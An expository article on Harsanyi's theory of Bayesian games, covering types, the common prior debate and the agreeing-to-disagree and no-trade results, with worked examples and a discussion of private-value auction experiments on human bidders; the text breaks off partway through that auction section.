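# Bayesian games as models of behaviour: Harsanyi's theory and its tests on people and simulated agents

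## Harsanyi's model of games with private information

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what others choose. A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff for every player at every combination of strategies. The usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing hers while the others keep theirs. Until the 1960s, theorists mostly assumed that all players know the whole game, including what everyone else wants. In a Bayesian game, each player instead knows something that the others do not. She assigns probabilities to what she does not know and revises them by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

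John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-born economist at the University of California, Berkeley, set out the model in three papers in 1967 and 1968. He shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics with John Nash and Reinhard Selten, and the Nobel organisation, on its page *John C. Harsanyi*, credits him with a theoretical foundation for the economics of information. Economists mostly use Bayesian games to work out what rational players would do in an auction or a negotiation. The same mathematics gives numerical predictions about actual players, and experimenters have compared these with the choices of people, programmed agents and, recently, language models. To judge such comparisons, readers need some knowledge of how Harsanyi built the model, because a prediction can go wrong at several points in it.

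### Two firms with secret costs

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I*, used the example of two firms that compete on price. Neither knows the other's costs or financial resources precisely, so neither can work out how much profit its rival would make from any given pair of price policies. In game theory terms, each firm does not know the other's payoff function.

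Harsanyi called this incomplete information and warned against confusing it with imperfect information, which is ignorance of earlier moves in the game, including chance moves. A poker player knows the rules and which hands beat which, but she has imperfect information because she can't see her opponents' cards. The two firms lack more basic knowledge, because the payoffs are part of the rules. By 1967 theorists had written a great deal about games like poker but very little about games like the firms'.

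He blamed the gap on an infinite regress. Firm 1's best price depends on its belief about firm 2's costs, which Harsanyi called a first-order expectation. But firm 2's price depends on what it believes about firm 1's costs, so firm 1 also needs a second-order expectation, a belief about that belief. Firm 2 reasons the same way, so firm 1 must also consider what firm 2 thinks firm 1 believes about firm 2's costs, and so on. If beliefs are probabilities, each level above the first is a probability distribution over the distributions of the level below. The number of expectations also grows with the number of players, so with four firms, each must form three first-order expectations and nine second-order ones. Harsanyi granted that the mathematician Robert Aumann had shown how to define such distributions properly, but still thought any model built from them would be hopelessly cumbersome.

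### From unknown rules to an unseen lottery

Harsanyi replaced the game the players do not fully know with a different one they do know, and argued that a rational player would act the same way in both.

Harsanyi began by reducing every kind of ignorance to ignorance of payoffs. A player may not know what physical results follow from the players' choices, how much someone values those results, or which strategies someone has. His example was an army that does not know how many guns the enemy has. Its ignorance can be described as not knowing how much destruction would follow if the enemy fired all its guns, or as not knowing whether the enemy can fire a thousand. He treated a strategy that a player does not have as one that she has but would never use, because its payoff to her is disastrously low. After this step, every player knows which strategies everyone has, and only the payoffs remain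 uncertain.

Next he collected everything that a player knows and the others may not into one list, which he called her attribute vector. He called each value the vector can take a "type" of that player. A firm's type covers its costs, its financial resources and how much it has found out about its rival, so two firms with identical costs can be different types. The model does not need to include facts that no player knows, because each player can average over them using her own probabilities.

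Harsanyi's key assumption was that there is a single probability distribution over all combinations of types, and that all the players know it. He called it the basic probability distribution. Later writers call it the common prior, and economists still dispute the assumption. For the two firms, the distribution covers four chance events. Two determine the firms' costs and resources, and two determine how much each firm learns about its rival.

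The new game begins with a chance move that draws a combination of types from the basic distribution. Each player sees only her own type, and then all choose their strategies. The players know all the rules of this game, including the odds. Firm 1, like the poker player, does not know the result of a chance move that has already happened. The game of incomplete information has become one of complete but imperfect information, so the ordinary tools of game theory apply. Course notes from UC San Diego use the term Harsanyi transformation for this step and, as is now common, the name Nature for the chance player.

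The two games are equivalent under two conditions. In the original situation a firm's probabilities are its own opinions, while in the lottery game they are objective chances, conditional on the firm's type. Harsanyi required the two sets of numbers to be equal. He also assumed what he called the Bayesian hypothesis, that a player assigns probabilities to whatever she does not know and maximises her expected payoff. Such a player uses an opinion of 70 per cent exactly as she would use a known chance of 70 per cent, so replacing one with the other does not change her choice.

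The swap is possible only if the players' separate opinions all fit one underlying distribution. Harsanyi called such games consistent. In the last of the three papers, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III*, he showed that the underlying distribution of a consistent game is essentially unique.

Harsanyi's model opens with a lottery that assigns each player a type, such as a firm's costs, though no one thinks costs are really drawn this way just before a firm sets its prices. He also offered a second reading, in which chance selects the players themselves from populations that contain every type in various proportions. He regarded this as a schematic picture of the social process that produced the situation, as seen by an outside observer who knows all that the players know in common but none of their private information. Selten suggested a third version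 to him, with a separate player for every type. If each of two firms has two types, four players choose strategies, and a lottery then picks one from each pair to play the game. The three versions give each type essentially the same information and incentives, but each has an artificial element. In the first, a player exists briefly without knowing her type. In Selten's, some players are fictitious, though it works even when no common distribution exists.

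The choice between readings affects what an experiment can show. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, distinguishes "genuine" incomplete information from unequal information about a chance move that really takes place, and notes that the same mathematical structure can represent both. Laboratory experiments usually have an early stage at which the players do not yet know their own types, but Manea, in *Bayesian Games*, observes that there is often no such stage when researchers model incomplete information.

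### Types, Bayes' rule and equilibrium

In its simplest form, a Bayesian game consists of a set of players, a set of actions and a set of types for each player, a payoff for each player that can depend on everyone's actions and types, and a prior probability distribution over the combinations of types. Some authors describe the same thing using states of the world and signals. In Osborne's *Microeconomic Theory II* (2018), for example, a player's type is the signal she receives about the state.

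Once a player learns her type, she updates the prior by Bayes' rule. For two players, the probability that player 1 assigns to player 2's type is

p(t₂ | t₁) = p(t₁, t₂) / p(t₁)

where p(t₁) is the sum of p(t₁, t₂) over all types of player 2. Take the two firms again, let each have either low or high costs, and suppose they buy the same raw material, so that their costs tend to move together. The prior might be:

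| | Firm 2 has low costs | Firm 2 has high costs |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 has low costs | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Firm 1 has high costs | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Before it learns anything, firm 1 thinks its rival has low costs with probability 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. If it then learns that its own costs are low, only the top row is still possible, and the probability that firm 2 also has low costs is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. By the same arithmetic, a high-cost firm thinks its rival has high costs with probability 0.8. If all four entries were 0.25, the probability would stay at 0.5, because one firm's costs would give no information about the other's. Lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare have a more extreme table, with three entries of one third and one of zero. In that table, a player of one type is certain of the other player's type, while a player of the other type considers both types equally likely.

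The same four numbers also deal with the regress. A low-cost firm 1 thinks its rival has low costs with probability 0.8, and a low-cost rival thinks firm 1 has low costs with probability 0.8. Firm 1 thinks its rival has high costs with probability 0.2, and a high-cost rival thinks firm 1 has low costs with probability only 0.2. So firm 1's average estimate of its rival's estimate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Every further level of the endless sequence of expectations can be calculated in the same way, so the players don't have to supply any of them separately.

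A strategy in a Bayesian game is a plan with one action for each type a player might be. In a Bayesian equilibrium, every type of every player chooses a best reply, an action that gives her the highest expected payoff given the other players' plans and her updated probabilities for their types. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II*, Harsanyi proved that the Nash equilibria of the lottery game are exactly the Bayesian equilibria of the original game.

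A player's strategy must include a plan for every type the player could have been. A low-cost firm's strategy, for example, includes a plan for high costs, even though the firm knows that its costs are low. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) explain in *Bayesian Games* that the rival does not know which type it faces, so its choice depends on what both types would do, and the low-cost firm must take that choice into account.

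One can look for an equilibrium by checking whether each player is content with her action once she learns her type, whatever that type is, or whether she is content with her whole plan beforehand. Manea shows that the two methods give the same answers as long as every type has a positive probability. The theory therefore predicts the same behaviour whether an experimenter tells participants their types and then asks for one choice, or asks for a complete plan in advance. Experiments are needed to test whether people do behave the same way under both procedures.

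### Meeting or avoiding

A small game illustrates the method. Two people choose separately between a Bach concert (B) and a Stravinsky concert (S). Player 1 wants company and prefers Bach, so she gets 2 if both choose B, 1 if both choose S, and 0 otherwise. Player 2 knows whether he wants to meet her or avoid her, but she does not. She thinks the probability that he wants to meet her is p. In each cell below, player 1's payoff comes first.

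| Player 2 wants to meet (probability p) | Player 2: B | Player 2: S |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: B | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: S | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

| Player 2 wants to avoid (probability 1 − p) | Player 2: B | Player 2: S |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: B | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Player 1: S | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

It is an equilibrium for player 1 and the meeting type of player 2 to choose B and the avoiding type to choose S, as long as p ≥ 1/3. The meeting type gets 1 from B and would get 0 from S, while the avoiding type gets 2 from S and would get 0 from B, so neither gains by switching. Player 1 has company at B only if player 2 is the meeting type, so her expected payoff from B is 2p. At S she would have company only if he is the avoiding type, for an expected payoff of 1 − p. She therefore has no reason to switch when 2p ≥ 1 − p, which means p ≥ 1/3. Osborne works through the case p = 1/2, where her expected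 payoff is 1 from B and 1/2 from S.

Suppose player 2 is the avoider. If player 1 knew this, no pair of definite choices would be stable, because she would always want to move to where he is and he would always want to move away. Her uncertainty makes a stable outcome possible. She goes to B because player 2 might want to meet her, and the avoider, who can work this out, goes to S to avoid her.

When p falls below 1/3, that equilibrium disappears and only equilibria with randomising remain. Player 1 would rather switch to S, but both types of player 2 would then switch too, and she would want to go back to B. In the equilibrium at p = 1/4, player 1 chooses B with probability 1/3, the meeting type always chooses S, and the avoiding type chooses B with probability 4/9.

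When p is above 2/3, the game has more than one equilibrium, because it is also an equilibrium for player 1 and the meeting type to choose S while the avoiding type chooses B. Even at p = 1/2 the prediction is not unique. The lecture notes *Bayesian Games* (2025) derive two more equilibria for that case, both with randomising. In one of them, player 1 and the meeting type each choose B two thirds of the time, the avoiding type always chooses S, and everyone's expected payoff is a third lower than in the simple equilibrium. Because the theory can make several predictions for one game, researchers have to specify which one they are testing.

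The same method works for the firms. Osborne sets up a version in which they choose quantities rather than prices, and only firm 2's costs are secret. As a numerical example, suppose the market price is 110 minus total output. Firm 1's cost per unit is 20, and firm 2's is 10 or 30 with equal probability. Each firm's best output is half of what remains of 110 after subtracting its own unit cost and the output it expects from its rival. In equilibrium firm 1 makes 30 units, a low-cost firm 2 makes 35 and a high-cost firm 2 makes 25. If firm 1 knew its rival's costs, it would make about 27 units against a low-cost rival, which would make about 37, and about 33 against a high-cost rival, which would make about 23. Secrecy therefore hurts a low-cost firm 2, which would prefer its rival to know its costs, and helps a high-cost one.

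Having more information can leave a player worse off, which cannot happen to a rational person deciding alone. *Bayesian Games* gives an example with two equally likely states. Player 1 can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one worth 4 if player 2 cooperates and 0 if he doesn't. Player 2 has a cooperative action and two selfish ones. One selfish action beats cooperating in the first state and is worthless in the second, and the other is the reverse. If he doesn't know the state, each selfish action is worth less to him on average than cooperating, so he cooperates, she takes the risk, and both get 4. If he learns the state, he will pick the selfish action that pays. If she knows he has learned it, she correctly expects this and plays safe, so she gets 1 and he gets 3.

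### What a test of the model tests

Suppose that an experimenter runs the concert game at p = 1/2, looks for the simple equilibrium, and sees someone in the role of player 1 choose S. Something in the model has failed, but it is not obvious what. The prediction rests on five assumptions at once:

1. The payoffs are as the model has them.
2. The players hold the stated prior.
3. They update it by Bayes' rule when they learn their types.
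4. They correctly predict the strategies of the other players, type by type.
5. They choose a best reply to what they believe.

If player 1 chooses S, any of several assumptions may have failed. She may dislike Bach, or be so wary of turning up alone that the numbers in the table misstate what she wants. She may think that only one person in four wants to meet her, in which case S is the better choice against the predicted strategies. She may expect the meeting type to go to S, the concert he likes best. Or she may believe everything the model requires and choose badly. Updating is the one assumption that the concert game hardly tests, because player 1 learns nothing and player 2 learns everything. A test of updating needs a design more like the correlated costs in the table above, in which a player's own type is partial evidence about someone else's.

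The last two assumptions are where a theory of rational play is most likely to differ from a description of behaviour, and Harsanyi did not present his theory as such a description. When Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey rejected the use of game theory's solution concepts in a paper on subjective probability, Harsanyi (1982) replied in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that these concepts are normative. They define rational action when all players expect each other to be rational, and he thought that discarding them meant discarding the information that the players are rational. This is a fair defence of equilibrium as a standard, but it gives little reason to expect that a student in a laboratory, matched with a stranger, will forecast the stranger's plan correctly.

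Laboratory experiments deal with the first two assumptions by design. To control payoffs, the experimenter assigns each participant a type and pays her according to it. In an auction experiment, for example, a participant draws a card that reads 7 dollars, and if she wins she receives 7 dollars minus the price she bid. No actual object is sold, so her private tastes don't affect what winning is worth. To control the prior, the experimenter replaces Harsanyi's imaginary lottery with a real one, drawing the types with dice or a random number generator. The experimenter also tells everyone the odds, often by reading the instructions aloud so that all the participants know the others have heard them. This comes close to the condition Battigalli calls transparency, where the description of the game is both true and commonly believed.

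The control over payoffs is good but not complete. Harsanyi pointed out that players may all know the money at stake and still not know how much risk another player would take to get more of it. In the concert game, a risk-neutral player 1 should choose B only if p is at least 0.33. If the value she places on money is proportional to its square root, the threshold rises to about 0.41. At p = 0.4 she would then be right to choose S, although that choice would be an error under a risk-neutral model. People may also care what the other participant earns, which the payment scheme does not prevent.

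Incentives can also be weak. Against the predicted strategies, player 1 gains 3p − 1 by choosing B instead of S. If payoffs are in dollars, that is 50 cents at p = 0.5 and 5 cents at p = 0.35. The theory predicts B in both cases, but it would be surprising if people chose it equally often.

An experiment that uses a real lottery and announces the odds can test whether people who share a prior update, predict and reply as the model requires. It can't show whether competing firms, voters or states in a dispute share a prior. But if the model fails in such an experiment, the cause must be in how participants update, predict or reply, and experimenters can separate these three. For instance, they can ask participants to state their beliefs, or replace the human opponent with a program whose strategy they announce in advance, so that participants don't have to predict it.

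## Beliefs about beliefs and the common prior

Harsanyi's lottery depends on two separate ideas, that a type can stand for all of a player's beliefs about beliefs, at every level, and that everyone's beliefs come from a single distribution. Mathematicians have since proved that types leave out almost nothing. Economists still argue about the single distribution, and this dispute affects what can be learned by testing a Bayesian game on firms or traders whose beliefs no experimenter controls.

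### A type as an endless list of beliefs

The table of the two firms' costs was enough to calculate every level of a firm's beliefs about its rival's beliefs. The type "low-cost firm 1" therefore determines the entire list of these beliefs, which theorists call a belief hierarchy.

It is less obvious that every such list is some type. A player might hold odd beliefs about beliefs that no list of types can reproduce. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir settled the question in 1985. Write S for the set of facts about which two players are uncertain, and Δ(S) for the set of all probability distributions over S. A player's first-order belief is a member of Δ(S). Her second-order belief is a member of Δ(S × Δ(S)), a joint distribution over the facts and the other player's first-order belief. Each further level brings in the other player's belief one level down. Mertens and Zamir kept only the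 coherent lists, in which no level contradicts another and the players take each other's coherence for granted. A player who gives rain a 0.8 chance at one level, for example, can't give it 0.6 at the next. If T is the set of all coherent lists, then under mild technical conditions

T ≅ Δ(S × T)

where ≅ means that the members of the two sets match one to one. A complete list of beliefs thus amounts to a single probability distribution over the facts and the other player's complete list. This is what a type's belief is in Harsanyi's model. The universal belief space consists of every combination of a fact from S and a coherent list for each player.

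Harsanyi's shortcut therefore excludes no coherent beliefs. But representing a particular list of beliefs may take a great many types, and Bonanno and Nehring (1996) point out in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information* that the number is not guaranteed to be finite. A model with two types per firm makes the strong assumption that each firm holds one of two particular endless lists and that everyone knows this.

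Bonanno and Nehring also give a small example of how artificial the states in such a model can be. One person is a game theorist who knows how to spell "Harsanyi". The other is sure that the spelling is "Harsaniy", and sure that they both think so. To represent these beliefs, the model needs a second state in which the name really is "Harsaniy". That state is there only to describe the second person's beliefs, and nobody supposes that the name might have turned out that way.

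### One distribution behind everyone's beliefs

One can check by arithmetic whether a given set of beliefs could come from a common prior p. Let a low-cost firm 1 give probability x to a low-cost rival, and a high-cost firm 1 give x′. Let a low-cost firm 2 give probability y to a low-cost firm 1, and a high-cost firm 2 give y′. If one prior lies behind all four numbers, then

x/(1 − x) × (1 − x′)/x′ = y/(1 − y) × (1 − y′)/y′

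because both sides equal p(low, low) × p(high, high) divided by p(low, high) × p(high, low). In the table, x and y are 0.8 and x′ and y′ are 0.2, so each side is 4 × 4 = 16. Now suppose that a low-cost firm 2 is less sure about its rival, so that y is 0.5. The right side falls to 1 × 4 = 4, and no prior fits the firms' beliefs.

Four numbers can vary here and one equation must hold, so arbitrarily chosen beliefs will almost never fit a common prior. Hellman and Samet (2012), in *How common are common priors?*, prove something similar for any finite model in which at least two players have two or more types. The beliefs that fit a common prior are "nowhere dense", which is one mathematical sense of being very rare. Little about people follows from this. Equal prices are also rare among all possible pairs of prices, yet two shops often charge the same price because competition pushes their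 prices together. Whether players' beliefs fit a common prior likewise depends on whether anything pushes those beliefs together.

When beliefs do fit a common prior, they generally determine it. In the table, a low-cost firm 1 thinks a low-cost rival is four times as likely as a high-cost one, so the first entry must be four times the second. The other types' odds fix the remaining entries in the same way, and the only prior that fits is 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. Harsanyi proved this uniqueness in general, with an exception, which is why he called the prior "essentially" unique. Suppose the two firms' costs are always the same, so that each firm is certain of its rival's costs. A prior of 0.5 on "both low" and 0.5 on "both high" produces these beliefs, but so does a prior of 0.9 and 0.1. The game is then two separate games, and the odds between them don't affect either firm's choice.

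### Harsanyi's defence of consistency

Harsanyi argued in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* that an analyst should use a consistent model unless there are special reasons not to. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, summarised the underlying view that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities.

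On this view, many inconsistencies are only apparent, and Harsanyi called them spurious. They arise because the analyst has left something out of the players' types, and adding it to the attribute vector removes them. Suppose two firms wonder whether the government will tax their raw material. Firm 1 puts the chance at 80 per cent and firm 2 at 50 per cent. If types record only costs, the firms seem to have different priors. But firm 1 may have read a forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time, and firm 2 may know that firm 1 has read it but not what it predicted. Once firm 1's type includes the forecast, both numbers follow from a single prior in which the tax has a 50 per cent chance and the forecast is right 80 per cent of the time whether or not the government imposes the tax.

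The remedy works only if the firms agree on how reliable the forecast is. If they don't, the analyst has to look for further information that explains the disagreement. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that this search will succeed, and anyone who believes it must is making an assumption about rationality.

Harsanyi did not make his whole theory depend on that view. In an inconsistent game each type can still choose a best reply to its own beliefs, so Bayesian equilibrium is still well defined. Kojevnikov and Song (2025), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, prove that an equilibrium exists under broad conditions even when the players' beliefs are mutually inconsistent.

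### Agreeing to disagree

Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two have quite different information. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that she knows it, and so on without end.

Suppose that four states are equally likely and that an event happens in states 1 and 4. Ann can tell whether the state is in {1, 2} or in {3, 4}. Bob can tell only whether it is 4. The true state is 1. Ann knows that the state is 1 or 2, so she gives the event probability 1/2. Bob knows only that it is 1, 2 or 3, so he gives the event probability 1/3.

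Ann and Bob already know each other's numbers, because Ann's would be 1/2 in any state and Bob's would be 1/3 in both states that Ann considers possible. But the numbers are not common knowledge. Bob can't rule out state 3, and in state 3 Ann would think the state might be 4, where Bob's number would be 1. So Bob is not sure that Ann knows his number, and the theorem does not apply.

Now let them announce their numbers honestly, in turn:

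1. Ann announces 1/2. Bob learns nothing, because she would have announced this in every state.
2. Bob announces 1/3, which rules out state 4. Ann knew that already.
3. Ann announces 1/2 again. In state 3 she would just have learned from Bob that the state was 3, and would have announced 0. Bob can therefore rule out state 3.
4. Bob now has only states 1 and 2 left, and announces 1/2.

Ann never changes her number, but by repeating it she gives Bob the information he lacked. The proof of the theorem starts from the smallest event that is common knowledge, which is {1, 2} at the end of the exchange. Ann's information divides this event into pieces, and if her posterior is common knowledge, it must be the same in every piece. Her posterior given the whole event is an average over the pieces, so it has that value too. The same holds for Bob. Since they share a prior, their posteriors given the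 whole event are equal, and so are the posteriors they actually hold.

Aumann's illustration used a coin of unknown bias. Two people who think every bias equally likely each toss it once in private, and one sees heads and the other tails. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, one exchange may not be enough, because 2/3 could come from one toss or from four. They would then have to keep exchanging revised numbers until the numbers were equal.

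### Why private information should not produce bets

*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) applied similar reasoning to markets. Its no-trade theorem concerns risk-averse traders who have already made every exchange that benefits them all, and who agree on how to interpret any new information. If each then learns something in private, they will not trade on it when it is common knowledge that the trade is possible and that everyone is willing. The only reason left to trade is the hope of a favourable bet, and the other side's willingness is evidence that the bet is unfavourable.

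They gave an example with five possible signals. Ann wins a dollar from Bob in one outcome and loses a dollar to him in the other. The prior is:

| Signal | Ann wins | Bob wins | Ann learns | Bob learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

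If the signal is 3, Ann learns that it is 3 or 4, and her chance of winning is 0.20/0.30, or two thirds. Bob learns that it is 2 or 3, and his chance is also two thirds, so both want the bet. Ann still wants it after considering whether Bob would accept on his own information, because he would accept at both 3 and 4, so she learns nothing from his acceptance.

The bet fails only if they reason further. Bob refuses at signal 1, where he would win one time in five. If Ann learns that the signal is 1 or 2, she should therefore refuse, because Bob will accept only at 2, where she wins one time in four. She should also refuse at 5, so by the same logic Bob should refuse when he learns that the signal is 4 or 5. That leaves only signal 3, where the chances are even, so anyone slightly averse to risk declines.

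Morris first proved a converse result in his 1991 thesis. Among people who don't mind risk, a mutually acceptable bet exists whenever there is no common prior. *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Morris, 2020) reviews the history of this result. The firms whose beliefs failed the test above, where a low-cost firm 2 gave its rival only a 0.5 chance of low costs, could make such a bet. Firm 2 pays firm 1 two dollars if both have low costs and one dollar if both have high costs. Firm 1 pays firm 2 six dollars if only firm 1 has low costs and three dollars if only firm 2 does. Both firms expect to gain whatever their costs, although the bet only moves money between them. A low-cost firm 1 expects to gain 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.40 dollars and a high-cost firm 1 expects 0.20. Firm 2 expects 0.50 if its costs are low and 0.40 if they are high.

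### The dispute over shared priors

Economists usually let people differ in their tastes without asking why. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why they don't treat probabilities the same way, since the standard theory of rational choice derives both separately for each person. He also thought Aumann's theorem counted against common priors, because apparently rational people often disagree in public, and an assumption that makes this impossible will fail to explain important features of the world.

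Aumann anticipated this objection in 1976 but did not find it conclusive, because people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic errors in judging probabilities. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* weakens the objection further by showing that the theorem needs more than a shared prior. It must also be common knowledge which prior the two people share, and that both update by Bayes' rule and only on truths. Lederman constructs cases in which two people share a prior and update correctly, but one of these facts is not common knowledge, and they knowingly disagree. Public disagreement is therefore weak evidence that people's priors differ.

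Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, objected that the common prior assumption may not mean anything. If types are only a way of writing down beliefs about beliefs, the players never had a prior at an earlier stage, and the states that nobody occupies are merely hypothetical. Bonanno and Nehring reproduce his example. One person knows whether it is raining. A second person doesn't, and gives rain a probability of 0.4 or 0.5. The first person thinks those two numbers equally likely, and all of this is common knowledge. No common prior fits these beliefs, but it is hard to say what the two people did wrong, since neither ever had a prior.

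In his reply, also in 1998, Aumann held that the common prior expresses the idea that differences in probability should reflect only differences in information. His student Yossi Feinberg looked for a version of the assumption that refers only to people's present beliefs, and independently found the result about bets. Bonanno and Nehring took a similar approach. In the rain example, they define a quantity whose expected value is 0.11 for the first person and 0.12 for the second, whatever the weather and whatever number the second person has in mind. The first person could openly agree to sell the second an asset worth that quantity for 0.115.

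This seems to answer Gul's objection about what a common prior means. A common prior exists when there is no bet that everyone would take, and one can ask whether such a bet exists without imagining an earlier stage. This is no reason to believe that real people have a common prior. In *Consistencies of Beliefs*, Hellman and Pintér (2025) go further than Gul and propose an interpretation of types in which the earlier stage has no meaning and a common prior is the absence of such bets.

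Some economists keep the common prior assumption because they worry that without it a theorist could choose priors to produce almost any outcome. Ziv Hellman describes this as the worry that "anything is possible" once priors may differ. That would be a serious drawback in a theory that researchers want to test.

### Testing shared priors outside the laboratory

Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, shows that in finite models, asking people what they believe, what they think others believe, and so on has almost no power to rule out a common prior. However many levels the researcher asks about, a common prior can account for the answers as long as the players agree on what is possible.

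In Lipman's example, an asset is worth 1 or 2. Its owner thinks 1 has probability 2/3, and a potential buyer thinks it has probability 1/3. If these beliefs are common knowledge, there is no common prior, and both would gain from a sale at 1.5. But the same beliefs about the value can arise from a common prior. Suppose there are four equally likely states, and the asset is worth 1 in states a and b and 2 in c and d. The owner can tell only whether the state is d, and the buyer only whether it is b. In state a, the owner considers a, b and c possible and gives the value 1 a probability of 2/3. The buyer considers a, c and d possible and gives it 1/3. The owner now thinks the state might be b, in which case the buyer knows the asset is worth 1, so this case differs from the original only in beliefs about beliefs. With more states, Lipman can move the difference to any level he likes, including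 levels higher than a given questionnaire asks about.

People speculate in enormous volumes, which the no-trade theorem forbids, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail. That condition need not be the common prior. Neeman (1996), in *Common Beliefs and the Existence of Speculative Trade*, shows that the theorem fails if traders have even slight doubts about each other's rationality, in which case any volume of trade is possible. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* lists other possible explanations, including attitudes to risk, limited reasoning and errors in passing on information.

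A researcher who observes the same people on many comparable occasions can sometimes rule out a common prior. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance of rain on exactly the days when another gives 10 per cent, and the reverse on all other days. On any single day, different information could explain the gap. It can't explain the whole pattern, because under a common prior the chance of rain on the days when the first forecaster says 90 per cent would have to be both 90 and 10 per cent. Morris's 2020 paper gives the general condition that separates patterns of beliefs a common prior allows from those it rules out. To use it, the researcher must assume that the occasions are alike and that the forecasters would expect the pattern she observes.

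Most field studies of auctions or bargaining have no record of the players' beliefs. The researcher assumes a common prior, often estimated from the same behaviour the model is supposed to explain. If the model then fits poorly, the prior may be wrong, or the players may not reason as the model assumes. She could instead ask the players for their beliefs and look for an equilibrium without a common prior, which often exists by Kojevnikov and Song's theorem. But she could ask about only finitely many levels of beliefs about beliefs, and would have to assume the rest.

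## Auctions in which each bidder knows her own value

In an auction experiment, a bidder's type can be a single number, the amount the object is worth to her. The auctions in this section have private values, so each bidder knows what the object is worth to her and would not change her mind if she learned the others' values. The values are also independent, so learning her own value doesn't change a bidder's beliefs about the others'. These auctions therefore test whether people predict their rivals' bids and respond well to them, but not whether they update their beliefs correctly.

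### The equilibrium bid

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, everyone submits a bid without seeing the others, and the highest bidder wins and pays what she bid. A bidder who bids her full value earns nothing even if she wins, so she has to bid less to make a profit. The lower she bids, the more she earns if she wins and the less likely she is to win.

Take two bidders who care only about their expected profit, which economists call being risk-neutral. Each value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 dollars. Suppose both use the same rule B(v), which gives a higher bid for a higher value. A bidder with value v could bid as if her value were some other number w. She would then win whenever her rival's value was below w, which has probability w/100, so her expected profit would be

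(v − B(w)) × w/100

In equilibrium she can't gain by choosing a w other than her true value, so the derivative with respect to w must be zero at w = v:

v − B(v) − vB′(v) = 0

The last two terms are minus the derivative of vB(v), so that derivative equals v. Since vB(v) is zero when v is zero, vB(v) = v²/2 and B(v) = v/2, so each bidder bids half her value.

Suppose a bidder has a value of 60 dollars, and her rival, whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 dollars, bids half of it. The rival's bids are then spread evenly from 0 to 50, so a bid of b wins with probability b/50. The bidder's expected profit, (60 − b) × b/50, is highest at b = 30, half her value, where she wins 60 per cent of the time and expects to earn 18 dollars.

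With n bidders, she must beat n − 1 rivals, so her probability of winning changes from w/100 to (w/100)ⁿ⁻¹. The same steps give B(v) = v(n − 1)/n. A bidder with a value of 60 bids 30 against one rival and 48 against four.

The rule does not require very accurate beliefs about rivals. *Regret and Feedback Information in First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok, 2008) shows that if rivals bid any fixed fraction of their values, a bidder's best bid is still (n − 1)/n of her value, provided that this is no higher than the highest bid they could make. If the bidder with a value of 60 wrongly thinks that her rival bids 80 per cent of his own value, her expected profit is (60 − b) × b/80, which also peaks at 30. So thinking that others bid a larger fraction of their values is no reason to bid more. Two well-known alternatives to equilibrium, the level-k and cursed models,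 give no reason either. *Level-k Auctions* (Crawford and Iriberri, 2007) shows that the usual level-k bidder bids exactly as in equilibrium when values are evenly spread, and that cursed equilibrium is the same as ordinary equilibrium whenever values are private.

### Paying the second-highest bid

In a second-price auction the highest bidder still wins, but she pays only the second-highest bid. Each bidder should bid exactly her value. Suppose a bidder's value is 60 and she bids 70. The extra 10 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between 60 and 70, and then she wins but pays more than the object is worth to her. If she bids 50 instead, the result changes only if the highest rival bid is between 50 and 60, and then she loses an object she could have bought for less than her value.

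This argument doesn't depend on what she believes about her rivals' values or bids, or on how she feels about risk. William Vickrey proposed the rule in 1961, and Kagel notes that its specific purpose was to remove the strategic uncertainty of a first-price auction. If bidders follow the theory, the seller earns the same on average under both rules. With two risk-neutral bidders and values from 0 to 100, the average price is 33 dollars.

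### What people bid

Vicki Coppinger, Vernon Smith and Jon Titus (1980) and James Cox, Smith and James Walker (1988) reported that people bid above the risk-neutral equilibrium in first-price auctions. Between those studies, Cox, Roberson and Smith varied the number of bidders and found bids significantly above the equilibrium whenever there were more than three.

Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, compared pricing rules using students at the University of Houston. The experimenters drew each value at random between 0 and 28.30 dollars, and everyone knew this range and the number of bidders. In first-price auctions, the equilibrium bid is 80 per cent of a bidder's value with five bidders and 90 per cent with ten. Bids exceeded this amount 78 per cent of the time with five bidders and 61 per cent with ten.

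Participants did respond to competition as the theory predicts. In some rounds each of them bid in a five-person and a ten-person auction at once, with the same value in both. All ten participants in the first-price version bid more, on average, in the larger auction.

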